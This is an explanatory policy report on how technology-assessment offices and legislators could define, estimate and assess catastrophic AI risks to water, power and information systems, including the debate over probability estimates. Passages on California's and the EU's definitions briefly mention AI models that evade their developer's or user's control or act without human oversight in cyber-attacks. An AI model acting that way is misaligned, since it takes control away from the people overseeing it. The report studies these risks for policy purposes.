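# How governments can assess catastrophic AI risks in misinformation, cyber-attacks and critical infrastructure

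## Technology assessment, foresight and the 2022 proposal to the US Congress

In October 2022 Lincoln Network, a US think tank later renamed the Foundation for American Innovation, asked Congress to commission a technology assessment of catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). A technology assessment is a structured study, made for lawmakers or government, of a technology's likely effects and the policy options they raise. The request appeared in a short blog post, *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2022). A Lincoln Network newsletter attributes the post to Deepesh Chaudhari, a senior fellow there. *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* (Graves and Johnson, 2023) announced the name change in April 2023.

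Chaudhari wanted Congress to have the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit office, examine AI risks in four areas. These were misinformation, cyber-attacks, the safety of critical infrastructure (power, water and other essential systems) and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. This report covers the first three. It discusses artificial general intelligence only where it bears on one of them, because it is a type of system rather than a type of harm.

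Chaudhari's first reasons were failures that had already happened, including the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets and sentencing software that ProPublica had reported to be racially biased. He also warned of larger harms: governments that use AI to track and repress their citizens, weapons so fast that they leave nuclear powers less time to think, and AI systems that nobody can reliably control. He thought too few people in government were looking into these risks. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had sponsored, closed in 2021. The GAO published an accountability framework for AI the same year, which he welcomed, but he wanted more attention to catastrophe. In 2019 a GAO article had called AI with broad reasoning abilities highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, but he believed newer forecasts had made that judgement out of date.

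In his post, Chaudhari did not say how much harm counts as a catastrophe, or how analysts should estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. The organisations whose work he told the GAO to read, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the research group AI Impacts, all came from AI safety, governance and forecasting, and none ran a power grid or a water company.

### Two offices that do this work

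A technology assessment body is a public office that carries out such studies. The GAO began checking federal spending in 1921 and took up technology assessment in 2002, some years after Congress had stopped funding its specialist Office of Technology Assessment. In January 2019, the GAO formed the team Chaudhari had in mind. According to the GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team had 49 people in 2019 and a projected 175 in 2025, and had published 32 technology assessments by early 2025. Most GAO work starts with a request from a committee or an instruction in law, but the office often begins technology assessments on its own initiative so that one study can serve several committees. The team could therefore have studied Chaudhari's subject without waiting for Congress to act on his post.

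Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, contracts out its technology assessments. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) since 1990, and its present contract lasts until August 2028. According to TAB's *About us*, neither the institute nor the Bundestag may instruct the office's staff on how to carry out their work. Any committee or parliamentary group can propose a topic. A small panel with one member from each party chooses among the proposals by consensus and reviews the finished report before publication. Parties find it harder to dismiss a study they all agreed to order, but a single unwilling party can presumably keep a topic off the list.

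Both offices have added foresight to their assessments. Foresight is the organised exploration of several possible futures to prepare policy, without predicting which will happen. At the GAO, the idea goes back to the mid-2000s, when its head, David Walker, described the office's job as "oversight, insight, and foresight". *Strategic foresight in the US Government Accountability Office* (School of International Futures, 2024) dates the office's Center for Strategic Foresight to 2017. TAB has expanded its own foresight work since 2023, focusing mainly on critical infrastructure. Its *Foresight für das Parlament* ("Foresight for Parliament") describes two linked steps. For the "resilience radar", analysts review the literature and hold workshops to find trends that could put a whole infrastructure system at risk. Members of parliament then pick one of the resulting themes for a "resilience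 check", in which researchers, companies, officials and civil groups work through scenarios and look for robust strategies. Bledow, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote the radar's *Foresight report on the water infrastructure system*.

A forecast, unlike foresight, is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that can later be checked against events. "There is a 5 per cent chance that a cyber-attack cuts off the water of a large US city before 2030" is a forecast. One outcome hardly tests a 5 per cent estimate, but a forecaster who makes hundreds of them builds up a record. Foresight produces no such record, and the School of International Futures concedes that the success of foresight is hard to measure. Chaudhari used the two ideas almost interchangeably, asking for foresight but relying on forecasts of when AI would reach human level for much of his evidence that the matter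 was urgent.

### From a question to a list of options

If a committee had taken up the proposal, it could have asked the GAO a narrower question, such as whether AI could help someone shut down a water supply. The GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) describes how a team would study such a question. The GAO defines technology assessment broadly, to include indirect and delayed effects on society, the economy and the environment as well as immediate ones. If a water company let AI software run its pumps, for example, the study should cover both the money it might save in the first year and the possibility that, ten years later, nobody on the staff could run them by hand.

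The team first settles the scope. It reads background material, holds early interviews and reviews the GAO's previous work, which in this case includes a 2004 assessment of cybersecurity for critical infrastructure and a December 2018 assessment on protecting the electric grid against geomagnetic disturbances. It then defines the terms of the question. "Someone" could be a foreign military, a criminal gang or an angry employee. "AI" could mean a general model that helps an outsider write attack code, or the software inside the plant. An outage could last an hour or a month. The handbook advises recording whatever is left out, because the scope limits the conclusions the team can draw.

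If the study is to include policy options, the team also states a policy objective, which must be worded neutrally. For example, the team could ask, "How could policymakers keep drinking water flowing as attackers gain AI tools?" The question "How should Congress license AI models to protect the water supply?" would be unsuitable because it assumes that Congress should license them.

GAO teams next draw up a design matrix that lists, for each research question, the information they need, where and how they will get it, and the limitations. The handbook sorts evidence into testimony, documents and physical observation. For the water question, the team would talk to plant operators, collect incident records and technical papers, and visit treatment works. More structured methods, such as surveys, make answers easier to compare and count. Looser interviews give more context and allow follow-up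 questions, which matters when the technology is so new that whoever writes a questionnaire may not know what to ask. The team can also trace chains of cause and effect, build simulation models or write scenarios.

Outside experts help at every stage, and the US National Academies help the GAO find them. To protect the office's independence, staff certify every two weeks that they have no conflict of interest with their assigned work, and managers review their financial holdings every year. Under the GAO's handbook, teams should also seek out people who disagree and guard against undue influence from any of them. By that standard, the team could have started with Chaudhari's reading list but would have had to add engineers, utilities, AI companies and sceptics.

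The last stage is to carry out the design, though the GAO describes the whole process as "highly iterative and nonlinear". A new AI model or a real attack partway through may require the team to revisit the study's scope. This is close to certain in an AI study of any length, and one remedy in the handbook is to publish findings as they become ready. Before publication, federal agencies and outside experts comment on the draft, and an independent analyst checks the sources for its information.

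At the end, the GAO gives Congress an account of the technology and, in many cases, a set of policy options, meaning actions that legislators, agencies, standards bodies, companies or others could consider. Its assessment of AI in forecasting storms, floods and wildfires had five options, and one on regenerative medicine had eleven. For the water supply, the options might include grants for manual back-up controls at small utilities, a duty to report intrusions, tests by AI developers of whether their models help with attacks on industrial equipment, and no change to the present rules. For each option, the team would describe factors such as its cost, legal implications, timing, uncertainty and possible side effects, and who those effects would fall on. It would not rank the options overall or endorse any of them.

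Chaudhari expected the study to recommend how Congress should spend money to address AI risks, and he imagined laws that would make other agencies follow the steps the GAO recommended. The GAO makes recommendations in its audits, but its technology assessments list policy options without ranking them. It defends this practice on the grounds that every option serves some goals at the expense of others, and that policymakers should choose between those goals. That is a good reason for a nonpartisan office, whose value depends on both parties trusting it. It is less satisfying for catastrophic risk, where the hardest decision is how much to spend against an event that may never happen, and an unranked list leaves that decision to legislators.

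### Who else would answer the water question

Several other professions could take up the same question, and their products are easy to confuse with a technology assessment.

| Kind of work | What its authors would ask | What they would deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | How does AI change the risk to water supplies, and what could policymakers do? | An explanation of the technology and its effects, with unranked policy options |
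| Foresight exercise | What might threaten the water supply in several different versions of 2035? | A few scenarios against which to try out policies |
| Audit | Has the agency that oversees drinking water done its job? | Findings, and recommendations to that agency |
| Intelligence assessment | Which states or groups want to attack water systems, and do they use AI? | A judgement about particular adversaries, often secret |
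| Forecast | How probable is a successful attack by a given date? | A probability that events can later score |
| Developer's safety testing | Can our new model carry out the steps of such an attack? | Test results for one model under the developer's conditions |

None of these can replace the others. A developer might find that its model can write working attack code for a common type of pump controller, but that wouldn't show whether any water company has such a controller that outsiders can reach. Auditors could find out how well the responsible agency checks for this, but only if someone has already defined good practice, which may not have happened for a new kind of attack. Intelligence analysts may know who is attempting such attacks but be unable to tell the public. A forecaster can estimate the overall risk without knowing which defence would reduce it.

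Technology assessors put such evidence together for decision-makers, so their work can hardly be better than what others have gathered and are willing to share. TAB (2026), in its activity report for 2024 and 2025, describes a similar completed study on cybersecurity in the food supply. The analysts examined digitalisation in farming, processing, logistics and retail, identified trends that could endanger supply, and pointed out where policy could strengthen security.

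### Threat, vulnerability, consequence

Analysts commonly break a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat is who or what could cause the harm. For the water supply, it might be a military hacking unit, an extortion gang, or control software that malfunctions without any attack. The vulnerability is the weakness the threat would exploit, such as a pump controller that still has its factory password and accepts connections from anywhere on the internet. The consequence is the resulting harm, such as dry taps or a hospital having to move its patients.

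AI can affect the threat, the vulnerability and the consequence. It may give a gang skills that it would otherwise have had to hire, which increases the threat. A company that hands control of its pumps to an AI system with no manual override creates a vulnerability. If the company then lays off its engineers, an outage of hours may become one of days, which makes the consequence worse even though the attacker is no more capable. This distinction matters for policy because testing AI models before release may reduce the threat from the gang but will not make up for the missing engineers.

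The level of risk combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. In the simplest version, for a deliberate attack, an analyst multiplies:

*level of risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × harm if it does*

The figures in this example are invented. In a given year there is a 20 per cent chance that someone makes a serious attempt on a city's water system, and such an attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. Success would leave 100,000 people without water for two days, or 200,000 person-days. The level of risk is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 × 200,000, or 2,000 person-days a year. If AI tools double the chance of success, the level of risk rises to 4,000. If they also double the chance of an attempt, because more people try, it rises to 8,000.

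The formula is known to have a problem with deliberate attacks, because attackers look for weak targets. A city that secures its controllers makes an attack less likely to succeed and probably less likely to be attempted, but the risk to a neighbouring city may rise. An analyst who estimates each factor separately and then multiplies them will miss these effects.

Multiplying likelihood by harm can hide the difference between a routine loss and a catastrophe. A burst main that is certain to leave 4,000 people without water for half a day once a year also comes to 2,000 person-days, the same as the original attack. But the water company can plan and budget for the burst main, whereas the attack has a one per cent chance of happening in any year and would overwhelm the company. Assessments of catastrophic risk therefore need to report likelihood and harm separately, whether or not they also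 report the product.

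## When a risk counts as catastrophic or systemic

Chaudhari's post set no threshold for a catastrophe. Lawmakers and analysts have since produced several definitions, whose thresholds differ by a factor of thousands. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, two months after his post, and its definitions are now in the U.S. Code. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, is the assessment that the Act called for. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes duties on companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The European Union's AI Act uses a different term, "systemic risk", which is defined in *Article 3* (European Commission).

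| Source | Term | How much harm | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code | Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or a setback to human civilisation worldwide; no figure | Arises from "events or incidents" |
| U.S. Code | Catastrophic incident | Extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area; no figure | Any disaster, natural or man-made |
| Willis and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk, as applied | Four kinds of consequence, with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as one yardstick | Slow harms count too |
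| California Legislature | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | A single incident, involving one of three kinds of conduct by an AI model |
| European Commission | Systemic risk | "Significant impact" on the EU market; no figure | Specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and able to spread along the value chain |

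### What each threshold is for

The figure of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion comes from a paper submitted to the United Nations disaster-risk office. Willis and colleagues kept it as one measure among several, because they thought an event that killed comparatively few people might still be catastrophic if it stopped governments and economies from working. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, societal instability (disruption of economies and government) and reduced human capability, which covers losses such as bodily health and people's control over their surroundings. For deaths they used broad bands, from "millions or fewer" up to billions.

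According to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the assessment was released around the end of October 2024, about ten months after its legal deadline. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The RAND team called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little evidence, from either experience or rigorous models, on how probable or severe it would be. They thought AI could worsen other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, and could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure. They listed ways to improve response and recovery for each of the other five hazards, but wrote that this was not applicable to AI because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. That conclusion seems hasty, since some preparations help whatever the cause, as a hospital's generator does whether a storm,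 a hacker or a faulty AI controller cuts its power.

California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is 200,000 times lower than RAND's threshold of 10 million deaths, but the two serve different purposes. RAND was helping a government plan for disasters on the scale of a nuclear war, whereas California's definition determines which risks an AI developer must assess and report. Large developers must publish how they judge and reduce catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. A low threshold means some extra paperwork for them. The number 50 was also not derived from a theory of catastrophe, and a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the figure as more than 100.

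The conditions on conduct narrow the California definition more than the numerical threshold does. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act with no meaningful human oversight in a cyber-attack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. If a criminal gang asked a model for attack code, directed every step itself and cut a city's power, killing 60 people, the death toll would pass the threshold. But on a plain reading the risk would fall outside the definition, because people supervised the attack and the model gave no help with a listed weapon. False information also falls outside, unless the model uses it to commit one of the listed crimes. An assessor who used this definition to study misinformation and cyber-attacks would miss much of the subject.

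### Two meanings of "systemic"

In finance and infrastructure, a systemic risk is the possibility that harm spreads through the links between parts of a system. If one bank fails, for example, the banks that lent to it may be unable to pay their own debts, and sound businesses may then be unable to borrow. Willis and colleagues note that the US Department of Homeland Security uses "systemic" in the same way, for the failure of one component that has consequences throughout interdependent systems. A systemic failure is not necessarily a large one, since a single broken signal that delays every train in a region also qualifies. Nor does large-scale harm have to be systemic, because an asteroid can kill millions of people even if the damage doesn't spread between systems.

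The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

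Regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold, the best-known number in the scheme, measures the computation used in training, not harm. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

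Under the code, a risk can be systemic without being able to set off chain reactions, the older meaning of the term. That ability is only one of six "contributing" characteristics, alongside others such as speed and difficulty of reversal. The essential characteristics are the Act's own conditions: frontier capabilities, market impact and spread along the value chain. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, but only as one example in a long list. The code also names four risks that companies must always consider: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control over a model. The first two bear directly on Chaudhari's subject.

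A risk can be systemic in either sense without being systemic in the other. If a small, outdated AI program that balances electricity supply failed and brought down neighbouring grids one after another, grid engineers would call that systemic. The AI Act's term would not apply, because frontier capabilities played no part in the failure. If a state-of-the-art model helped someone manipulate a head of government, the AI Act's term might well apply, since the code's entry on manipulation includes high-stakes decision-makers, even though no failure would have passed from one component to another.

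Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, explains how the meaning of "systemic risk" changed when the term moved from finance to AI. Financial systemic risk arises within a network of institutions, and regulators can learn from past crises such as that of 2008. Many of the risks in the AI Act arise from the way models interact with society, and they remain speculative and diffuse. Carey concludes that the term stands in for uncertainty about what AI will do, and that the Act leaves companies to decide much of what it means. The code partly addresses this by naming four risks, but companies still have to identify any others themselves and set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The financial meaning is more useful for studying power, water and communications, because it focuses on the links between systems.

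### Acute and chronic risk

British officials sort risks by pace as well as by size. In the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, an acute risk is an event severe enough to need an emergency response. A chronic risk is a longer-term challenge that erodes the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. The UK Government published the analysis on 8 July 2025 as its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks, to complement its existing register of acute risks. Its 26 entries, grouped under seven themes, include separate ones for AI, changing cyber threats, disinformation and misinformation, and dependence on a few global technology companies.

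The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed the method. Their staff gathered literature on each risk and had experts inside and outside government challenge it. To look ahead, they used existing government scenarios and held workshops where there were none. They then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other. Antimicrobial resistance, for example, is a chronic risk that makes outbreaks of infectious disease worse.

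The UK Government says traditional probabilistic assessment is "less effective" for chronic risks because they are systemic and enduring. A forecast needs an event and a date, but disinformation is already here, so estimating how likely it is doesn't help an analyst. The UK's register of acute risks scores each one for likelihood and impact, and a process without a date is hard to place on that scale. An analyst could instead choose a threshold, such as "fewer than one adult in five trusts television news by 2035", and forecast that. The forecast would be useful, but it would leave out most of what makes the decline in trust matter.

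The officials recommend an exercise instead. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, writes a short scenario in which they interact, and traces the consequences over twenty years or more. One of their examples combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages. Attackers use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and companies cannot find enough defenders to hire. Someone who studied the three risks one at a time could easily overlook that shortage. The list does not rank risks by seriousness. It groups AI and plant pests under different themes, but a minister with money for only one of them would need some other basis for choosing.

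### Whether slow and combined harms belong in the assessment

A harm can build up slowly on its own, and several harms can combine in an afternoon. People who want assessors to count such harms usually argue for both at once. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes the case for combined harms, a "polycrisis" being a set of crises that make one another worse. He regards his account as complementary to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk, in which smaller AI-related harms weaken society until a further shock brings it down. With a premise added to cover slow harms, the argument runs:

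1. An outcome is catastrophic because of how bad it is, however long it takes to arrive.
2. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
3. Together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
4. The combined harm could be large enough to count as a catastrophe.

It follows that an assessor who counts only sudden events, or who tests each harm separately against the threshold, may miss a catastrophe.

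Willis and colleagues accept the premise about timing. They count both a sudden catastrophe, such as an asteroid might bring, and a collapse that the continued spread of AI through critical infrastructure might cause through slowly accumulating harms. The claim that AI will cause several kinds of harm is hard to dispute. Bales lists cyber-attacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents and lost jobs, among others. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he described the cyber abilities of language models as rudimentary. That description is now out of date, which strengthens his point.

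Another invented example illustrates the claim about interaction. A cyber-attack cuts off water to 100,000 people for two days, or 200,000 person-days without water. On an ordinary day, a false rumour that the water is poisoned might lead 10,000 people to avoid the tap for one day before the water company refutes it. But if the rumour spreads during the attack, people may not believe the company's denial. If half of the 100,000 then refuse to drink tap water for ten days after the supply returns, that adds 500,000 person-days, for a total of 700,000.

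*interaction = harm together − (attack alone + rumour alone) = 700,000 − 210,000 = 490,000 person-days*

An analyst who assessed the attack and the rumour separately would miss 70 per cent of the harm. The interaction can also reduce the harm. People who have seen many fakes may be harder to fool, and AI may help defenders more than attackers. Bales sets such benefits aside because he wants to examine how things could go badly wrong, but a public assessor has to include them.

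His last step, from combined harm to catastrophe, is the least certain. He defines catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship. He also assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to keep up. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study. Legislators can reasonably care about much smaller disasters, and it is easier to argue that combined harm could reach that lower threshold.

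If "catastrophic" is defined this broadly, it may no longer help anyone set priorities, such as what to fund first. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so both could pass the UN paper's threshold every year. If slow harms also count, with no time limit, almost any serious and persistent problem qualifies, since a hazard that kills 100,000 people a year causes 10 million deaths in a century.

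RAND's team took a global catastrophe to be something new that might make civilisation collapse. That excludes heart disease, which civilisation has withstood. On this view, a slow harm belongs in the assessment if it could overwhelm the institutions that normally cope with trouble. The test is workable as long as the analyst has to name the breakdown, the period in which it would happen, and the steps that lead to it from the harm. "AI will erode trust" would fail, but "Within ten years so few people believe official warnings that a flood evacuation fails" is specific enough for evidence to count against it, and the analyst can then ask whether the deaths would pass the chosen threshold. Harms that fail the test can still go into an analysis of chronic risks. Because the test keeps a disease that kills 20 million people a year off the list of catastrophes, no government should set its whole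 budget by that list.

### Four hard cases

A five-day power cut across the United States would be an acute event and, under the 2022 Act, almost certainly a catastrophic incident, but it is doubtful that it would set back civilisation "at the global scale". The Act's drafting confuses the matter, because systemic failure of critical infrastructure can meet its definition of a global catastrophic *threat*, and that definition does not mention global scale. In any case, the planning rules in the U.S. Code require emergency planners to prepare for something as bad. They must assume that several kinds of infrastructure are down, that state and local governments barely function and that the armed forces can give little help.

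Under California's law, the cause of the power cut matters more than its length. The deaths could easily pass 50, but the definition would apply only if the power cut had a qualifying cause, such as an AI model attacking the grid without meaningful human oversight. Lost wages and production might not count towards the billion-dollar threshold, which covers damage to property. In the EU, the classification would depend on whether a frontier model's capabilities had made the attack possible. A power cut caused by a storm would meet neither definition, even if it did the same damage.

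The results are almost reversed when automated persuasion swings a close election. California's definition does not apply, because nobody dies and no property is damaged. The EU's code fits much better, because harmful manipulation that undermines democratic processes is among its four named risks. A regulator would still have to show that the risk was specific to the most capable models, and an older, cheaper model might also be able to shift the few thousand votes that decide a close race. Bales thought in early 2025 that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results up to then, but a small effect is enough when the margin is tiny. The severity depends mostly on what happens next. A wrongly decided election is not a catastrophe if the winner governs within the law and faces the voters again four years later. The word fits better if the winner abolishes elections,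 or if half the country refuses to accept the result and public authority breaks down.

If one AI supplier failed everywhere at once, the hospitals, banks and grid operators that rely on its model would all lose it together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw. It is systemic in the older sense, even if no hospital's failure causes a bank's, because one of the finance definitions that Carey quotes treats parts that fail together as evidence of systemic risk. It may not be systemic under the AI Act, because a broken data centre can take an old model offline as easily as a new one, so the risk is hardly specific to frontier capabilities. A dangerous error in the newest model, copied into thousands of products, would be more likely to qualify. California's definition would not cover an ordinary outage,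 however large the losses, because a model that stops working has not done anything on the state's list. The UK's approach handles this case best. Under it, dependence on a few technology companies is a chronic risk that officials can reduce over years, and a supplier's sudden failure is an acute event that they can rehearse for.

A decade of falling trust in news falls outside California's definition because it has no date and no single incident, and it is a poor fit for the "events or incidents" in the federal one. Under RAND's reading of the federal law, it would count as a slow harm if it did enough damage to government. The EU's category is broad enough to include harm to "society as a whole", but an analyst would struggle to show how much of the decline came from frontier models rather than politics or older technology. The decline fits easily among the UK's chronic risks. To treat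 it as a catastrophe, an assessor would need to show how distrust could lead to breakdown, for example if people ignored a true warning about contaminated water because they no longer believed any warning. Distrust would then make an acute event deadlier, and the assessor should count the extra deaths as a consequence of that event.

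## Whether likelihood can be estimated for events without precedent

Analysts need a likelihood to work out a level of risk, but when US agencies first assessed AI risks to critical infrastructure, almost none gave one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave nine federal agencies 90 days to assess the AI risks in the sectors they oversee, such as water, energy and finance. The agencies sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for elections. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared these assessments with six activities drawn from federal guidance on risk.

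| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | What the rest lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Details such as sources |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify the potential risks | 0 | Likelihood, in nearly every case |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | A measure that combines likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One assessment had none |
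| Match those measures to the risks | 0 | Seven did part of this and ten did none of it |

Only one assessment gave any estimate of likelihood. The GAO thought the omission in the others caused a practical problem, because agencies that hadn't evaluated the level of risk struggled to say which protective measure was meant for which danger.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the speed at which uses of AI were changing. Officials at DHS's cybersecurity agency added that there was little historical data and that this might not change. But the template DHS had sent out did not ask for likelihood, and most agencies said they had followed it. The deadline and the template could explain the missing estimates, so the audit is weak evidence that likelihood can't be estimated. The GAO did not name the sectors because the material was sensitive, so outsiders cannot see how the one exception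 arrived at its figure.

DHS accepted the GAO's recommendation to fix the guidance and promised to do so by 31 March 2025. In February 2026 the GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with completion expected on 31 March 2027. DHS explained that a March 2025 executive order had paused the underlying infrastructure policy for review, and that it did not expect final guidance from that review until June 2026. Even if DHS finishes by March 2027, guidance that asks for likelihood will come more than three years after the first assessments.

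### The argument against giving a number

Perhaps the agencies were right to leave likelihood out. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Extinction is a far more extreme event than a failed water supply, but much of their argument could apply to any disaster that has never happened:

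1. A government that imposes costs on people must be able to justify the estimate behind its decision.
2. An estimate can rest on comparable past cases, on a reliable model, or on the forecaster's own judgement.
3. No past case is close enough to the event in question.
4. Nobody has a reliable model of it.
5. Nobody can check a forecaster's skill at judging events this rare.

It follows that the estimate is only an opinion, and that a government should not base costly policies on it.

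Car insurers have good past cases for estimating a driver's risk, because they can use the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons are useless for judging the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

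Asteroid impacts are an example of a catastrophe that scientists can model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extend that curve to impacts larger than any on record. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. An AI catastrophe would depend on inventions, companies and governments, for which there is no comparable curve.

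The remaining option is to rely on judgement, but forecasters' judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for the median superforecaster. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 per cent or more, and the lowest quarter of superforecasters' estimates were too close to zero to read from a chart of the results.

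Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't settle who is right. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never reports a figure below 1 per cent. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a million, the second forecaster overstates it by a factor of 10,000. Yet with the most common scoring methods, an observer would need between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts to be confident that the first forecaster was better.

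### What the other side answers

People who want a likelihood estimate usually start from the decision it will inform. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, which advises organisations to rank risks by harm weighted by likelihood and to spend in proportion. An official who ranks by harm alone will always put the worst imaginable event first, however unlikely it is.

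Events differ in how far they lack precedent, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. Extinction has no precedent, but intrusions into infrastructure do. In February 2024, for example, US agencies and their foreign partners warned that hackers backed by China were seeking footholds in American infrastructure systems for use in a future crisis. An analyst can start with the rate of known intrusions and outages, then estimate how much AI changes it. The adjustment for AI is still a guess, but the starting rate comes from counting actual cases.

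The lack of reliable models is also less severe for infrastructure. Engineers can calculate how long a reservoir will last once the pumps stop. Nobody has a tested model of the whole path from an AI system to a loss of water supply, but an analyst can estimate each step separately and combine the estimates. This method has its own difficulties, which belong with the discussion of causal models. Human behaviour is the weak part, because even a perfect model of the pumps would not predict whether anyone will attack them.

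As for the charge that the number is only opinion, leaving it out doesn't remove the opinion. Suppose that manual back-up controls cost $50 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of an outage that does $10 billion of damage. (These figures are invented.) Going by expected cost alone, the controls are worth buying if

*½ × yearly chance of the outage × $10 billion > $50 million*

which means a yearly chance above 1 per cent. A minister who buys the controls on these grounds is acting as though the chance is higher than that, and a minister who refuses is acting as though it is lower. Neither has to know whether it is 2 per cent or 6 per cent. So an analyst may be able to help with a very rough estimate, provided that the whole range falls on one side of the line.

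A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defended probability estimates on different grounds in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The article argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who has predicted AI progress well. An official who writes only that an attack is "possible" cannot be proved wrong, whatever happens. The article adds that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios without replacing them.

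Narayanan and Kapoor worry that officials misread probability estimates. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent, a figure about a thousand times higher than Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. That does happen, but words like "unlikely" can be misread in the same way, and the misreading is harder to notice.

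The premise about justification depends on what the estimate is for. Narayanan and Kapoor are considering policies such as restricting the open release of AI models, which would take freedom away from companies and users. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants such restrictions, so they set aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the danger. An office like the GAO, which lists options without endorsing any, has to look for both overestimates and underestimates, and some of its options, such as grants for manual controls, don't restrict anyone.

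Their argument largely succeeds against using a single probability of extinction to justify drastic laws. It is much weaker against a rough estimate of how likely an attack is to cut off a city's water within five years. They themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which involve events common enough to test a forecaster's accuracy.

### How analysts collect and score judgements

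When there are few records of past events, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine expert judgements. In the Delphi method, the organisers put the same questions to a panel in several rounds. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone the range of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Later rounds also resolve disagreements that arose only because experts read a question differently, but they cannot add information that nobody on the panel has.

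Many expert panels give each member equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative in which the experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out. For a study of water systems, one might ask how many utilities reported an intrusion last year. Experts reply with a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer. If an expert's ranges contain the answer about nine times in ten, she is well calibrated and her opinion on the real questions counts for more. An expert whose ranges contain it only four times in ten is overconfident and may get no weight. Narrow ranges earn extra credit, because a range as wide as zero to a million would contain the answer but be of no use. The method's main weakness is that it assumes experts who are good at estimating last year's intrusions will also be good at judging an attack that has never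 happened.

Forecasts that events will settle can be graded with a scoring rule. The commonest is the Brier score:

*score = (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't*

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives a 5 per cent chance of an attack scores 0.0025 if no attack happens and 0.9025 if one does. The score is "proper", which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalises misplaced certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

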